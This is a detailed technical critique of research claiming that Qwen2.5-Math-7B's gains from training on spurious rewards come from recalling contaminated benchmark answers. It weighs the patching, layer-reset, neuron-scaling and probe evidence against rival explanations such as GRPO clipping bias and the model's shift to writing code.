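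Judging by their results, Yan and colleagues probably replaced the outputs of individual components and left the rest of the base model's residual stream in place. They give separate results for MLPs and attention heads, and they report a steep fall in the recovery score at layer 21 with no later return. If they had replaced the whole stream after a given layer, at every position and every step, the patched network would have been the tuned model up to that layer and the base model above it. Patching after the last layer would then have reproduced the tuned model almost exactly, so the score would have had to approach 1 by the end.

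### What the patches recovered

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, patching the MLPs recovered considerably more accuracy than patching the attention heads. The recovery stayed high across the middle layers up to layer 20, then dropped steeply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that the MLPs store the knowledge behind the gain and that the signal is fully present in layers 18 to 20. The other three models they patched at this scale did not show this pattern.

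| Model | Change in accuracy after training on incorrect rewards | Recovery when the base model receives tuned states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | large gain | high across the middle layers, then a steep drop at 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | large gain | no middle-layer peak, similar to Llama and OLMo |
| Llama3.1-8B | little change | very low, with no trend across layers |
| OLMo2-7B | little change | no significant recovery and no trend |

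The larger effect of replacing MLPs, compared with attention, is hard to interpret. If the researchers replaced one attention head at a time, they compared a whole MLP with a small part of an attention block. Even in a fair comparison, a large effect from the MLPs could reflect a change in how the model calculates or in what it retrieves.

Llama and OLMo are weak controls here because spurious rewards hardly improved them. When the tuned model is no better than the base model, there is no improvement to transfer, and the denominator of the recovery formula is close to zero. We would expect low recovery whether or not successful training usually works through the middle-layer MLPs. Yan and colleagues take the contrast as confirmation that the circuit is a symptom of contamination and not a general effect of RLVR. To support that, they would need to test a model that improved without contamination,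 and OLMo2-7B trained on correct rewards would again be a good candidate. If copying its middle-layer MLP states into the base model also raised accuracy, the pattern would not be specific to recall.

Qwen3-8B is a more informative comparison, and its results are harder for the recall account to explain. Yan and colleagues report that it started from a high score and improved dramatically after training on incorrect rewards, which they call strong initial evidence that it is contaminated and that the training activated the contamination. By their account, copying the tuned model's middle-layer states should have restored much of that improvement, but the results did not show this pattern. They argue that leakage and its activation are much weaker in Qwen3-8B, and the smaller changes in its partial-prompt results support this. But then something else must have produced most of its gain, and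 the same thing could have contributed to the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Alternatively, Qwen3-8B may recall answers through other components or in a more distributed way. In that case, low recovery in Llama and OLMo would not rule out recall in those models.

Qwen3-8B did show the same pattern of lens readings and JSD scores as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If that pattern can occur when patching recovers nothing, it is not a reliable sign of the circuit that patching is supposed to reveal.

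Yan and colleagues also patched Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using its 38 wrong-to-right problems from MATH-500. They summarise each profile across the layers by its area, which was 0.0789 for the MLPs and 0.0498 for attention. The paper doesn't define this area, but the figures fit the share of problems affected, averaged over the model's 28 layers. There are 1,064 combinations of problem and layer, and 84 successes for the MLPs and 53 for attention would match the reported areas to four decimal places. On this reading, patching an MLP affected 3 of the 38 problems on average, and patching attention affected just under 2.

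A sign-flip test gave a probability of about 0.0007 that chance would produce so large a difference. The test takes the difference between MLP and attention in each matched pair of results, flips the signs of a random selection of these differences many times, and counts how often the average is as large as the real one. The paper doesn't specify whether the pairs were problems or layers. If they were layers, the test would overstate the certainty, because neighbouring layers tend to behave alike. Either way, the result is evidence that MLPs and attention differ, but not that particular layers play a special role. The difference is about one problem per layer.

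Yan and colleagues add that the "largest mean FFN drop occurs at L18" in this model (FFN is the feed-forward block, or MLP). This is the closest they come to reporting a peak inside the anchor layers at the smaller scale. A drop suggests that the intervention damaged the tuned model instead of improving the base model, so this result may come from a different kind of experiment than the 7B results.

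### Whether the pattern singles out layers 18 to 20

A high plateau in recovery that ends at layer 20 is weak evidence that layers 18 to 20 in particular matter. Suppose the recovery score were 0.7 at layers 12, 15 and 19 and 0.2 at layer 21. Layers 18 to 20 would then differ from the earlier layers only in coming just before the drop. If the tuned model first triggered retrieval in these layers, the MLPs before them would have no such signal to pass on, so recovery should be low until about layer 18 and then rise. Yan and colleagues instead describe recovery as consistently high across the middle layers, which fits a change that begins earlier in the network at least as well as one that begins at the anchor layers.

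The height of the plateau also depends on the baseline, and Yan and colleagues don't give a formula for recovery. If they set the ends of the scale from their original sorting of the problems, the base model would count as 0 per cent on the wrong-to-right group and the tuned model as 100 per cent. But the base model solved 78 per cent of the MATH-500 group on the retest, so a patch that did nothing would appear to recover 0.78 of the gap. If they used the retested scores of 78 and 98 per cent instead, the same patch would score zero.

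If the patching experiment used the labels in this way, the plateau could be the base model's ordinary performance, and the drop at layer 21 could be damage from the patch. Low recovery in Llama and OLMo would also fit, because those base models would fail most of the same problems again on a second attempt. Two results fit less well. Patches that did nothing would leave accuracy equally high for attention and MLPs, so this explanation requires the attention patches to have lowered accuracy. Qwen3-8B also started from a high score, so it would be expected to show a plateau too. The explanation is therefore uncertain, but Yan and colleagues could easily check it by plotting the unpatched base model's accuracy, under the same settings, next to the patched results.

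Chance also matters more with the corrected baseline, because the two models are then only 20 percentage points apart. If the experiment used 128 problems and random sampling, an accuracy of 78 per cent would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, which is about 0.18 in the recovery score. Differences between neighbouring layers would need to be considerably larger than this to be meaningful. A steep drop might well be large enough, but the exact edges of a plateau would be hard to place.

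The drop may mark the point where the two models' states stop being interchangeable. At layer 21, the base model's attention and earlier layers have produced a residual stream that suits its own MLP, but the patch replaces that MLP's output with the tuned model's, which was computed from a different stream. If the copied output doesn't fit the base model's stream, the patched model can do worse even though that output contains everything the tuned model needs. Yan and colleagues describe the drop as a sign of "feature space divergence". If this mismatch is the cause, the drop shows where patching stops working, not where the tuned model finishes retrieving an answer.

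*Represented but misread* (2026) provides direct evidence that a hybrid can behave unlike either of the models it combines. The study copied states in both directions between base models and their supervised fine-tuned versions, at 12 layers between 2 and 32. In Apertus, an open model, the fine-tuned version scored −0.04 on the study's measure. When the base model received the fine-tuned model's states at the positions after the text in the prompt, its score fell to −0.48 at layer 12, a larger change than the whole difference between the two models. Because a hybrid can score so far below the model that supplied the states, low accuracy at layer 21 in Yan and colleagues' experiment needn't mean that the tuned model's useful signal has gone.

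The apparent location of the difference between the models also depended on the direction of copying. In Apertus, copying states from the fine-tuned model into the base model lowered the base model's score from layer 4 onwards, but copying in the other direction fully restored the fine-tuned model's score only at layers 14 to 20.

The choice of token positions mattered just as much. In OLMo 2, the base model scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned model −0.50. When the researchers copied the fine-tuned model's states into the base model at the text's tokens, the base model scored between −0.17 and −0.05 at every layer tested. Copying them at the positions after the text gave a score of −0.50 at layer 12, matching the fine-tuned model. The same layer could therefore appear to carry none of the difference or all of it, depending on which positions the researchers patched. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Yan and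 colleagues don't report which positions they patched or the results of copying base states into the tuned model.

*How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the direction of copying matters. Copying states from a run that succeeds into one that fails tests whether those states are enough to restore the behaviour, given everything else in the failing run. Copying from the failing run into the successful one tests whether the behaviour needs them. Restoring one of two components is enough if either can produce the behaviour alone, but damaging just one then has no visible effect. If the behaviour requires both, damaging either one stops it, and restoring only one does not bring it back. A plateau across many layers could come from a network with many such backups, in which no single layer is necessary. Yan and colleagues test necessity separately,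 by resetting the tuned model's weights.

Even a clear peak would not show where the model stores its answers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared the layers that causal tracing highlights for a fact with the layers where editing that fact works best. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer to edit. A state can be important at one depth while the weights that determine it lie elsewhere, so the claim that certain MLPs are the primary storage needs evidence beyond the finding that patching them helps.

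Two controls that need little compute would make the patching results much easier to interpret. First, researchers could test whether accuracy drops at layer 21 because the late layers are fragile. They would add random noise to the base model's MLP outputs, equal in size to the difference between the two models' outputs at each layer. If accuracy also fell at layer 21 with noise, the original drop would be weak evidence about recall. Second, they could repeat the patching experiment with a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on correct rewards, to see whether the same layers account for that model's improvement.

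Patching the models on newly written problems could separate recall from other improvements. The problems would need to match MATH-500 in difficulty, and the tuned model would need to reliably solve them more often than the base model. If states from layers 18 to 20 also closed the gap between the models on these problems, they would be carrying a general improvement, such as a better choice of method or a more reliable format. If the states helped only on problems whose text the base model can complete from the opening words, recall would be a much more likely explanation.

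## Resetting layers and scaling neurons

Patching changes a model's internal states while it runs, but not its weights. Yan and colleagues also altered the tuned model itself by restoring the base model's weights in chosen layers and by scaling the output of individual neurons. They then combined the scaling with a probe that determines when to apply it. If layers 18 to 20 trigger recall, weakening them should make the tuned model lose the answers it recalls but keep the answers it works out.

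### Putting the base weights back

The base and tuned models have the same architecture, so researchers can copy a layer's weights from one into the other. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) used two tests of this kind on trained networks, with no further training. The first returned a layer to the weights it had before training, and the second replaced its weights with new random numbers. The study called a layer critical if the network then performed noticeably worse, and ambient if it did not.

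For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, "before training" means the base model. Resetting a layer therefore undoes what reinforcement learning changed but keeps what the layer learned in pretraining, whereas replacing its weights with random numbers destroys both. Yan and colleagues reset only the MLP weights. The table gives percentage accuracy on wrong-to-right problems.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
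|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 98 | 88 |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Only layers 21–22 tuned | 80 | 32 |
| Base model | 78 | 50 |

Resetting the anchor layers removed 12 points of the tuned model's 20-point lead over the base model on MATH-500, and 16 points of its 38-point lead on MinervaMath. Resetting layers 21 and 22 removed 6 and 10 points. Training's changes to these MLPs therefore seem to contribute to the gain.

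Yan and colleagues conclude that the anchor layers are the primary storage for memorised knowledge, but a reset can't show this. They say the base model already held the answers before training. A reset restores the base model's weights, so it can remove a route to those answers but not the answers themselves. They also describe the anchor layers as a trigger for retrieval, which fits the result better. The result would also fit a change that made the model stick to the expected format or stop repeating itself.

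All thirteen percentages reported for these tests in the 7B model are even. With a group of 128 problems, about half of the rounded percentages would be odd, and the chance of all thirteen being even would be about 1 in 8,000. The tests therefore probably used 50 problems from each benchmark, which makes each problem worth two percentage points.

On that assumption, the model solved 6 fewer problems on MATH-500 and 8 fewer on MinervaMath after the anchor layers were reset. A total drop of 14 problems is unlikely to be luck. The comparison between the two groups of layers is much less certain, because the resets differ by only three problems on each benchmark. If three problems changed and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Pooling the benchmarks gives six problems and a probability of about 3 per cent, but only if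 no problem changed in the other direction.

The anchor group also has three layers, while the adapter group in this test has only two. Resetting the anchor group lowered scores by 4.0 points per layer on MATH-500 and 5.3 on MinervaMath, compared with 3.0 and 5.0 for the adapter group. So the claim that the anchor layers matter more is based on a small difference, some of which comes from resetting more layers.

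The experiment lacks a comparison with other layers. If training had spread the gain evenly over all 28 layers, resetting any three would remove about 11 per cent of it. The anchor reset removed 60 per cent on MATH-500 and 42 per cent on MinervaMath, so the gain looks concentrated. But a reset can also lower accuracy by combining weights that no longer work together. Resetting three layers outside the claimed trigger, such as 10 to 12 or 23 to 25, would show how much accuracy the model loses in those cases.

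The always-right problems can't serve as this comparison because the base model solves them too. Resetting layers to the base model's weights should therefore let accuracy hold up, however the trained model reaches its answers. Yan and colleagues do report that the resets hardly affected these problems, but they infer from this that genuine reasoning is spread across the network and doesn't depend critically on the anchor layers.

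### Keeping only the tuned layers

The opposite test puts the tuned weights into a few layers of the base model. If layers 18 to 22 contained the whole circuit, replacing those layers should bring the base model's score close to the tuned model's. On MinervaMath, this hybrid scored 46 per cent, below the base model's 50 and far below the tuned model's 88. With tuned weights only in layers 18 to 20, it scored 42 per cent.

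Yan and colleagues take these results to mean that neither group of layers is sufficient alone and that the two work together as a circuit. But the two groups together weren't sufficient either. The difference between 46 and 50 per cent is only two problems, so the tuned layers may not have harmed the base model. However, they produced none of the 38-point gain.

These results also make the reset experiment harder to interpret. On MATH-500, the two resets removed 12 and 6 points, a total of 18 of the 20 points gained. If those losses came only from removing the gain, one would expect layers 18 to 22 to transfer most of the gain to the base model. No such result is reported for MATH-500, and on MinervaMath the transfer failed completely.

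As in patching, a hybrid can do worse than both the base model and the tuned model. With only layers 21 and 22 tuned, the hybrid solved 32 per cent of the MinervaMath group, nine problems fewer than the base model. Yan and colleagues say this is because the adapter layers can't work without the signal from the anchor layers. That is possible, but a general mismatch between tuned and untuned layers would have the same effect, and it could also account for part of the accuracy lost in the resets.

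The anchor layers might need input from earlier tuned layers, which would explain why they don't help the base model. But then the change that starts the retrieval would lie before layer 18, and the anchor layers would pass on its effect.

### Randomising the anchor layers

When Yan and colleagues filled the anchor layers with random weights, accuracy on the MATH-500 group fell to 34 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the base model. They take this as a sign that the layers are critical to retrieval. As with the damaged matrices in the JSD test, the fall shows only that the network needs these layers, not that it uses them for retrieval.

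Random weights in other layers might do as much harm. Nepal and colleagues found that Qwen models could no longer write coherent text without layer 1, which has no special role in the recall account. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) skipped individual layers, passing each layer's input on unchanged, and measured errors on GSM8K and MATH-500. Skipping late layers caused the most errors. Both studies removed one layer at a time, whereas the 34 per cent figure comes from disrupting three at once.

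The layers that change most during training also aren't necessarily the ones a network needs most. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) describes earlier work on image classifiers in which the late layers changed a lot during training but could be reset to their weights from early in training, or even to their random starting values, with little harm. Image classifiers are very different from language models, but the example shows why each layer needs its own test.

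Interpreting the 34 per cent figure requires the same measurement for other groups of three layers and for always-right problems. If randomising layers 18 to 20 also cut accuracy on always-right problems to about a third, the layers would be important for solving mathematics problems in general. If accuracy on those problems stayed high, the case that these layers have a specialised role in recall would be much stronger.

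### The clean benchmark and the smaller model

On LiveMathBench, the wrong-to-right group stayed at 70 per cent in every ablation condition, while the always-right group was more sensitive. The pattern on MATH-500 was the reverse. Yan and colleagues cite the steady 70 per cent as direct evidence that the anchor layers encode contaminated knowledge rather than general reasoning.

However, the group is probably very small. An accuracy of exactly 70 per cent requires a multiple of ten problems, and the tuned model solves only 21 of the 100 LiveMathBench problems in a later test. The sorting allowed four attempts per problem, so the group could be somewhat larger. If it has ten problems, a drop of 12 points would be about one problem. The result would also be uninformative if the base model scored 70 per cent on the same group, because there would be no gain for a reset to remove.

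Yan and colleagues don't specify whether the flat result includes the randomised anchor layers. It would be more impressive if it did, because randomising those layers cut accuracy on MATH-500 to 34 per cent. If it left accuracy on these problems unchanged, that would be hard to explain unless the layers did something specific to MATH-500.

Resetting the supposed recall layers affected the always-right group on LiveMathBench, the problems that both models had solved. This fits their account less well, because they describe the benchmark as having no leaked answers. Some problems may have been sorted into this group by luck, which could explain part of the effect, but the result still weakens the claim that reasoning doesn't depend on these layers.

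The effect was largest in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smaller model. On its 38 wrong-to-right problems from MATH-500, resetting layers 18 to 20 cut the number solved from 15 (39.5 per cent) to 1 (2.6 per cent). With only layers 21 and 22 tuned, the model solved none.

A loss of 14 problems out of 15 is too large to be chance, but how to interpret it depends on how many of the same 38 problems the base model solves when retested, which Yan and colleagues don't report. If the base model solves one or none, layers 18 to 20 are necessary for almost the whole gain in this model. But it might solve ten, given how well the larger base model did on its retest. The reset model would then be far worse than the base model, and most of the drop would be damage from mixing the two models' weights.

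### Choosing and scaling neurons

The resets act on whole MLPs. To test individual neurons, Yan and colleagues ranked those in each layer by a score and changed how strongly the top ten contribute, out of more than 14,000. They first read each neuron's output vector as a list of tokens, in the same way as the logit lens, and kept the ten most likely. They then compared this list with the tokens of the correct answer, $y$:

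$$s_i = |k_i| \left(1 + \lambda\, \frac{|\text{Top-10}(v_i) \cap \text{Tokens}(y)|}{|\text{Tokens}(y)|}\right)$$

Here $k_i$ is the neuron's strength and $v_i$ is its output vector read as tokens. The fraction is the share of the answer's tokens that appear among the top ten tokens of $v_i$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of that share.

Suppose the answer is "4" and $\lambda$ is 1. A neuron with a strength of 2 that does not have "4" in its top ten scores 2. A neuron with a strength of 1.2 that does have "4" in its top ten scores 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so it ranks higher. The score therefore depends on both how active a neuron is and whether the correct answer is in its top ten.

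While the model generates its solution, the intervention multiplies the strength of each selected neuron by a constant:

$$\hat{k}_i = \alpha k_i$$

A scaling factor of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 switches it off and 3 triples its contribution. In the main results, layer 18 was the most sensitive to scaling. Suppressing its selected neurons lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. Scaling neurons in layer 25 lowered accuracy regardless of the factor. On the clean benchmark, scaling had no systematic effect.

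These effects are small, and their reliability depends on the number of problems tested. Yan and colleagues describe the data as the full leakage datasets. If that means all 772 problems in MATH-500 and MinervaMath, the changes at layer 18 correspond to about 29 and 34 problems. But their more detailed results, which cover all 28 layers and six scaling factors on the same benchmarks, change in steps of 2.5 points. That suggests only 40 problems were used, in which case the larger change, 4.4 points, would correspond to fewer than two problems.

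The detailed results also look noisy. Most of the accuracies lie between 37.5 and 50 per cent, with no smooth trend as the scaling factor increases. One of the best results, 57.5 per cent, comes from scaling neurons in layer 12, which plays no part in the claimed circuit. With 168 combinations of layer and factor, some will stand out by chance. Yan and colleagues point to the gains from amplifying layer 18 and the losses from switching off neurons in layers 22 and 23, but comparing these effects with those of scaling random sets of ten neurons would show how unusual they are.

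They also report that the selected neurons are most active at layers 19, 21 and 24, which they say matches the anchor layers and the lens readings. But only one of these three layers is an anchor layer, and the three do not include layer 18, where scaling had the largest effect.

### Whether the scaling supplies the answer

Choosing the neurons by the correct answer is a more serious problem. Tripling the contribution of neurons that promote "4" may simply make the model more likely to output "4", and suppressing them may make a correct "4" less likely even when the model calculated it. Accuracy could then rise and fall with the scaling factor even in a model that had memorised nothing.

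The score uses the absolute value of the strength, so a neuron can rank highly even if its strength is negative, which means it pushes against the tokens in its list. A very active neuron can also rank highly without writing any part of the answer. The answer's influence on the selection depends on $\lambda$, but Yan and colleagues don't give its value.

The clean benchmark offers some evidence against the objection. Neurons were chosen by the same rule for that benchmark, so accuracy should have risen there too if amplification simply gave the model the answer.

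But slightly amplifying the correct token changes the answer only when the model is already close to giving it. Suppose amplification multiplies the correct token's probability by 1.35 relative to every other token. If the token starts at 45 per cent and its main rival at 50, their ratio becomes about 61 to 50, so the correct token is now more likely. If it starts at 2 per cent and the rival at 90, the ratio becomes only 2.7 to 90. The tuned model fails most LiveMathBench problems, so it is probably further from the right answer there than on MATH-500. Many of its mistakes may also occur early in a long solution, where making the digits of the final answer more likely would not help.

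Question 213 of MATH-500, for example, asks for an infinite sum of fractions built from Fibonacci numbers, and the answer is 2. According to Yan and colleagues, the model answered incorrectly both normally and with the selected neurons suppressed, but correctly when they tripled the neurons' strength. They suggest that amplification opened a latent shortcut to the stored answer.

The amplified solution lists twenty partial sums, supposedly the output of a program. They pass 2 at the sixth term and end at 2.519, but the model writes that they approach 2 and gives 2 as its answer. Since every term is positive, the series can't converge to 2 once its partial sums have passed it, so the answer did not come from the written calculation. The model may have recalled it, but the researchers had also tripled neurons selected partly for writing "2".

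The logit lens readings for this run don't help distinguish recall from reasoning. The answer appears abruptly in the last two layers, a pattern that Yan and colleagues treat as a sign of absent recall in Llama and OLMo. For question 42, amplifying the neurons made "4" more likely and made a formatting token the top prediction at layer 22, one layer earlier than usual. Suppressing them had the opposite effect. Both results would also follow if the neurons simply helped the model write its answer.

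Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by targeting a wrong answer. For a problem whose answer is 4, they could amplify neurons chosen for their overlap with "5". If the model then wrote 5 about as readily as it wrote 4 in the original experiment, the intervention would be supplying answers. If it kept writing 4, the original neurons would have a more specific role. As another check, researchers could set $\lambda$ to zero so that the choice of neurons depends on activity alone.

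### A probe that decides when to intervene

The third intervention does not use the correct answer. Yan and colleagues apply their layer-19 probe, which they trained to recognise wrong-to-right problems, to each prompt. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, they halve the strength of the 50 layer-19 neurons it ranks highest. Otherwise they leave the model unchanged. They propose this as an audit, in which a correct answer counts as dependent on the shortcut if it disappears when these neurons are suppressed.

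| Problems | Times the probe triggered | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong-to-right | 79 of 128 | 100.0 | 85.16 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| OlymMATH, easy problems in English | 0 of 100 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| OmniMATH, sample of 100 | 3 of 100 | 36.0 | 35.0 |

The model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers on the MATH-500 group. Using McNemar's test, Yan and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.000004. This is the probability that all 19 changes would go in the same direction if the intervention had no effect and changes in either direction were equally likely. It equals the probability that 19 coin flips all match.

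That assumption fails here because the group contains only problems that the model had solved. It started at 100 per cent, so no answer could change from wrong to right, and even a random disturbance would produce only losses. In the reset experiment, the tuned model scored 98 per cent on its MATH-500 group without any intervention, so a fresh run might lose two or three of the 128 problems by chance. Nineteen losses is well above that. But halving 50 other active neurons could also change the wording of a solution and lead to errors, and without testing this, it isn't clear how many of the losses are specific to the probe's neurons.

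Of the 79 answers that the probe flagged, 60 (76 per cent) were still correct after suppression. This is close to the base model's 78 per cent in the reset experiment, which fits the idea that suppression removes the benefit of training. The model may have recalled those 60 answers by another route or worked them out.

The results on fresh problems are less informative than they appear. Yan and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on a set of control prompts, so about 1 in 100 control prompts triggers the intervention. If the 330 fresh problems resembled the controls, we would expect about 3.3 to trigger it, and 3 did. Yan and colleagues don't specify which prompts they used as controls.

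Accuracy on three of the four fresh benchmarks stayed the same because the model ran on them without any intervention. In a lay summary for the conference, Yan and colleagues write that weakening the shortcut leaves performance on fresh questions "mostly unchanged", but in this test they almost never weakened it on those questions. They could instead suppress the neurons on every fresh problem. If the model then lost a similar share of its correct answers, the neurons would be involved in more than recall.

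The probe still triggered on 62 per cent of the wrong-to-right problems, so it detects some difference between them and fresh problems, whether that is familiarity or just the style of MATH-500. Testing it on always-right MATH-500 problems and on newly written ones in the same style would help show which.

### Steering along a single direction

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of intervention in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They looked for one direction in the residual stream that separates questions requiring reasoning from those requiring memory, rather than for a circuit. They studied four models of seven to nine billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families, but no Qwen model.

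The reasoning questions came from GSM8K and its multilingual version, and the memory questions included PopQA, a set of questions about facts. They divided MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by asking GPT-4o to rate how much reasoning each question needed. They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question and subtracted the average for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions:

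$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}$$

If the averages were (5, 1) for reasoning questions and (1, 3) for memory questions, the direction $r$ would be (4, −2). To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of $r$ to its internal state. Adding 0.1 times $r$ to a state of (2, 2) gives (2.4, 1.8), which is slightly closer to the reasoning average. Subtracting it moves the state towards the memory average.

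Hong and colleagues steered models towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards memory on the rest, using separate validation questions to choose the steering strength. Gemma2-9B improved from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro. Gains on GSM8K were smaller, ranging from 0.8 points for OLMo2-7B to 4.1 for Llama3-8B.

Hong and colleagues steered the models away from reasoning and tested them on GSM-Symbolic, which takks 100 GSM8K problems and creates 50 versions of each with different numbers and other details. Accuracy fell more on these altered problems than on the originals. With mild suppression, accuracy on the original GSM8K rose slightly. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could partly answer it from memory.

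This comparison has an advantage over the clean benchmarks that Yan and colleagues use, because the altered problems are similar to the originals in subject and style. It still doesn't prove recall, because the original problems may be slightly easier for the model, or the model may have learned a method that works best with familiar phrasing. Steering can also have side effects that are worse on less familiar text.

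Another of their results has a selection problem like the gated test's, but in the opposite direction. They took 184 questions that Llama3-8B had answered incorrectly and whose internal states lay on the wrong side of the boundary between reasoning and memory. After steering, the model got 21 per cent of them right. Since it had started with none right, its score could not fall, and random steering or a second attempt would probably have corrected some answers too.

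The direction may also reflect the subject of a question more than how the model answers it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested a similar direction in Qwen3-0.6B on 400 questions matched for length, half from mathematics benchmarks and half from trivia. The direction separated the two groups almost perfectly. But a classifier that used only the words in the questions was right 96 per cent of the time, so the model's internal states could differ by subject without showing whether it reasons or recalls.

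This distinction matters for leaked mathematics problems. Such a problem looks like a reasoning question even if the model has memorised the answer, so a direction based on subject matter would put it on the reasoning side.

Reinforcement learning may also change the direction. Nabi compared the base model with a version trained with GRPO and calculated the cosine between their directions, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine averaged 0.453 across layers, an angle of about 63 degrees, although each model's own direction still separated the groups. Because the tuned model was a public release, other differences between the models may have contributed. Even so, it is safer to recalculate the direction before steering a tuned model than to reuse the base model's.

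Researchers could easily apply the altered-number test to the neurons and layers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They could suppress layer 19 on wrong-to-right problems from MATH-500 and on the same problems with different numbers, using only problems that the tuned model reliably solves. If the model then failed many of the original problems but few of the altered ones, that would be strong evidence that the layer helps it recall answers. If it failed both equally often, that would suggest that the layer helps it solve the problems.

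## Other explanations of gains from spurious rewards

Patching and resetting suggest that training changed something that affects Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers, but recall is only one possible change. Other researchers have traced the gains to a bias in the training algorithm, the chat template, the model's initial strength, or labels that were less wrong than they seemed. Several of these can be true together, because a full explanation has to cover both how a reward without information can push a model in a consistent direction and why that push raises the score.

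### Clipping bias and the shift to code

Under coin-flip rewards, no kind of answer has an advantage on average, so Shao and colleagues look for the push in GRPO's clipping. For each token, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here $A$ is the answer's advantage and $r$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps $r$ between 0.8 and 1.2 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

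While $r$ stays between 0.8 and 1.2, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average. Once $r$ passes 1.2, a positive advantage has no further effect but a negative one still does, so the average push is downward. Below 0.8, only a positive advantage has an effect, so the average push is upward. In both cases, clipping moves the token's probability back towards its old value.

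For very likely tokens, this effect works in only one direction. If a token started at a probability of 0.85, its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so nothing pulls it down. If it falls below its lower limit of 0.68, the average push is upward. A token that started at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and is pushed back if it crosses either one. Over many updates, the model should do more of what it already tended to do.

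One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to write Python without running it. Shao and colleagues found code in 65 per cent of the model's MATH-500 answers before training and in about 90 per cent or more after training on any spurious reward. Before training, 60.9 per cent of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of answers without it. To test whether code contributed to the gain, they encouraged it with a prompt that asked for Python and, separately, with a reward for using it. Both raised accuracy. Code is rare or unhelpful in Llama and OLMo, which could explain why spurious rewards do little for them.

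The shift to code can't explain the whole gain, however. If code answers stayed 60.9 per cent accurate, a model that always used code would score 60.9, up 11.5 points from its starting score of 49.4. Random rewards raised its score to 70.8. To reach that score through the shift alone, the model would have had to solve 89 per cent of the problems it had previously answered without code. Its code answers probably also became more accurate, perhaps because it repeated itself less or recalled more.

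### Training without clipping

If clipping causes the gain, the gain should disappear without it. Shao and colleagues removed or avoided clipping in several ways and report that the results became more erratic, with little or no improvement on average.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the true average direction of the reward more closely. With random rewards, RLOO and REBEL left Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy flat, while GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another with a different random seed. They also built a task with no language model, in which an agent chooses between two options with the same average reward. GRPO shifted the agent towards whichever option it had favoured at the start, while a basic policy-gradient method did not. This is good evidence that GRPO can amplify existing tendencies without any leaked answers,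 although the mixed results across seeds suggest the effect on a benchmark score depends partly on chance.

Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Shao and colleagues with nearly the same settings. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping was active on at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least about 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and they consider that correction too small to carry a useful signal.

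The ratio is weaker evidence than the training runs. Under random rewards, the unclipped part of each update points in a random direction, so most of it cancels over many updates. After 300 updates, random steps of size 17 would add up to a distance of about 294 (17 times the square root of 300). Clipping corrections of size 1 that always pointed the same way would add up to 300. Real corrections won't align perfectly, and the true ratio may be well above 17, but a small bias can still matter over a long training run.

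The runs without clipping are harder to dismiss, because if random rewards improve the model on average in those runs, clipping bias can't be the main cause of the gains. But the results were so erratic that Chen's and Shao's groups may have obtained different averages simply because they ran different seeds. They also used different default prompts.

Their experiments also count against sharpening as a general explanation. Without clipping, accuracy could still improve while the model's entropy rose, so those gains did not come from concentrating on answers that were already most likely. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the effects of the two clipping limits and finds that the lower one raises entropy and the upper one reduces it.

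### Contamination and newly generated arithmetic

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely tokens but disagree about what this amplifies. They argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already assigns a high probability to leaked answers but not to the expected answer format. Once the model has learned the format, it outputs the answers it had memorised.

To test this, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems that could not have been in any existing model's training data. A program combines integers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions of 1 to 20 steps. Each length has 1,000 problems. They trained separate models on the 5-step and 10-step sets, with 700 problems for training and 300 for validation.

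The answers are often long decimals, such as 6490.42220471333, so a reward for exact matches would almost always be zero. They used a graded reward instead:

$$R = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

The model's answer is $a$, the correct answer is $b$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100 and the model gives 99.5, it loses 0.25 for the absolute error and 0.0025 for the relative error, so it gets a reward of about 0.75. If the correct answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,580, it still gets about 0.5. The reward can therefore rise because the model's estimates are closer, even if no more of its answers are exactly right.

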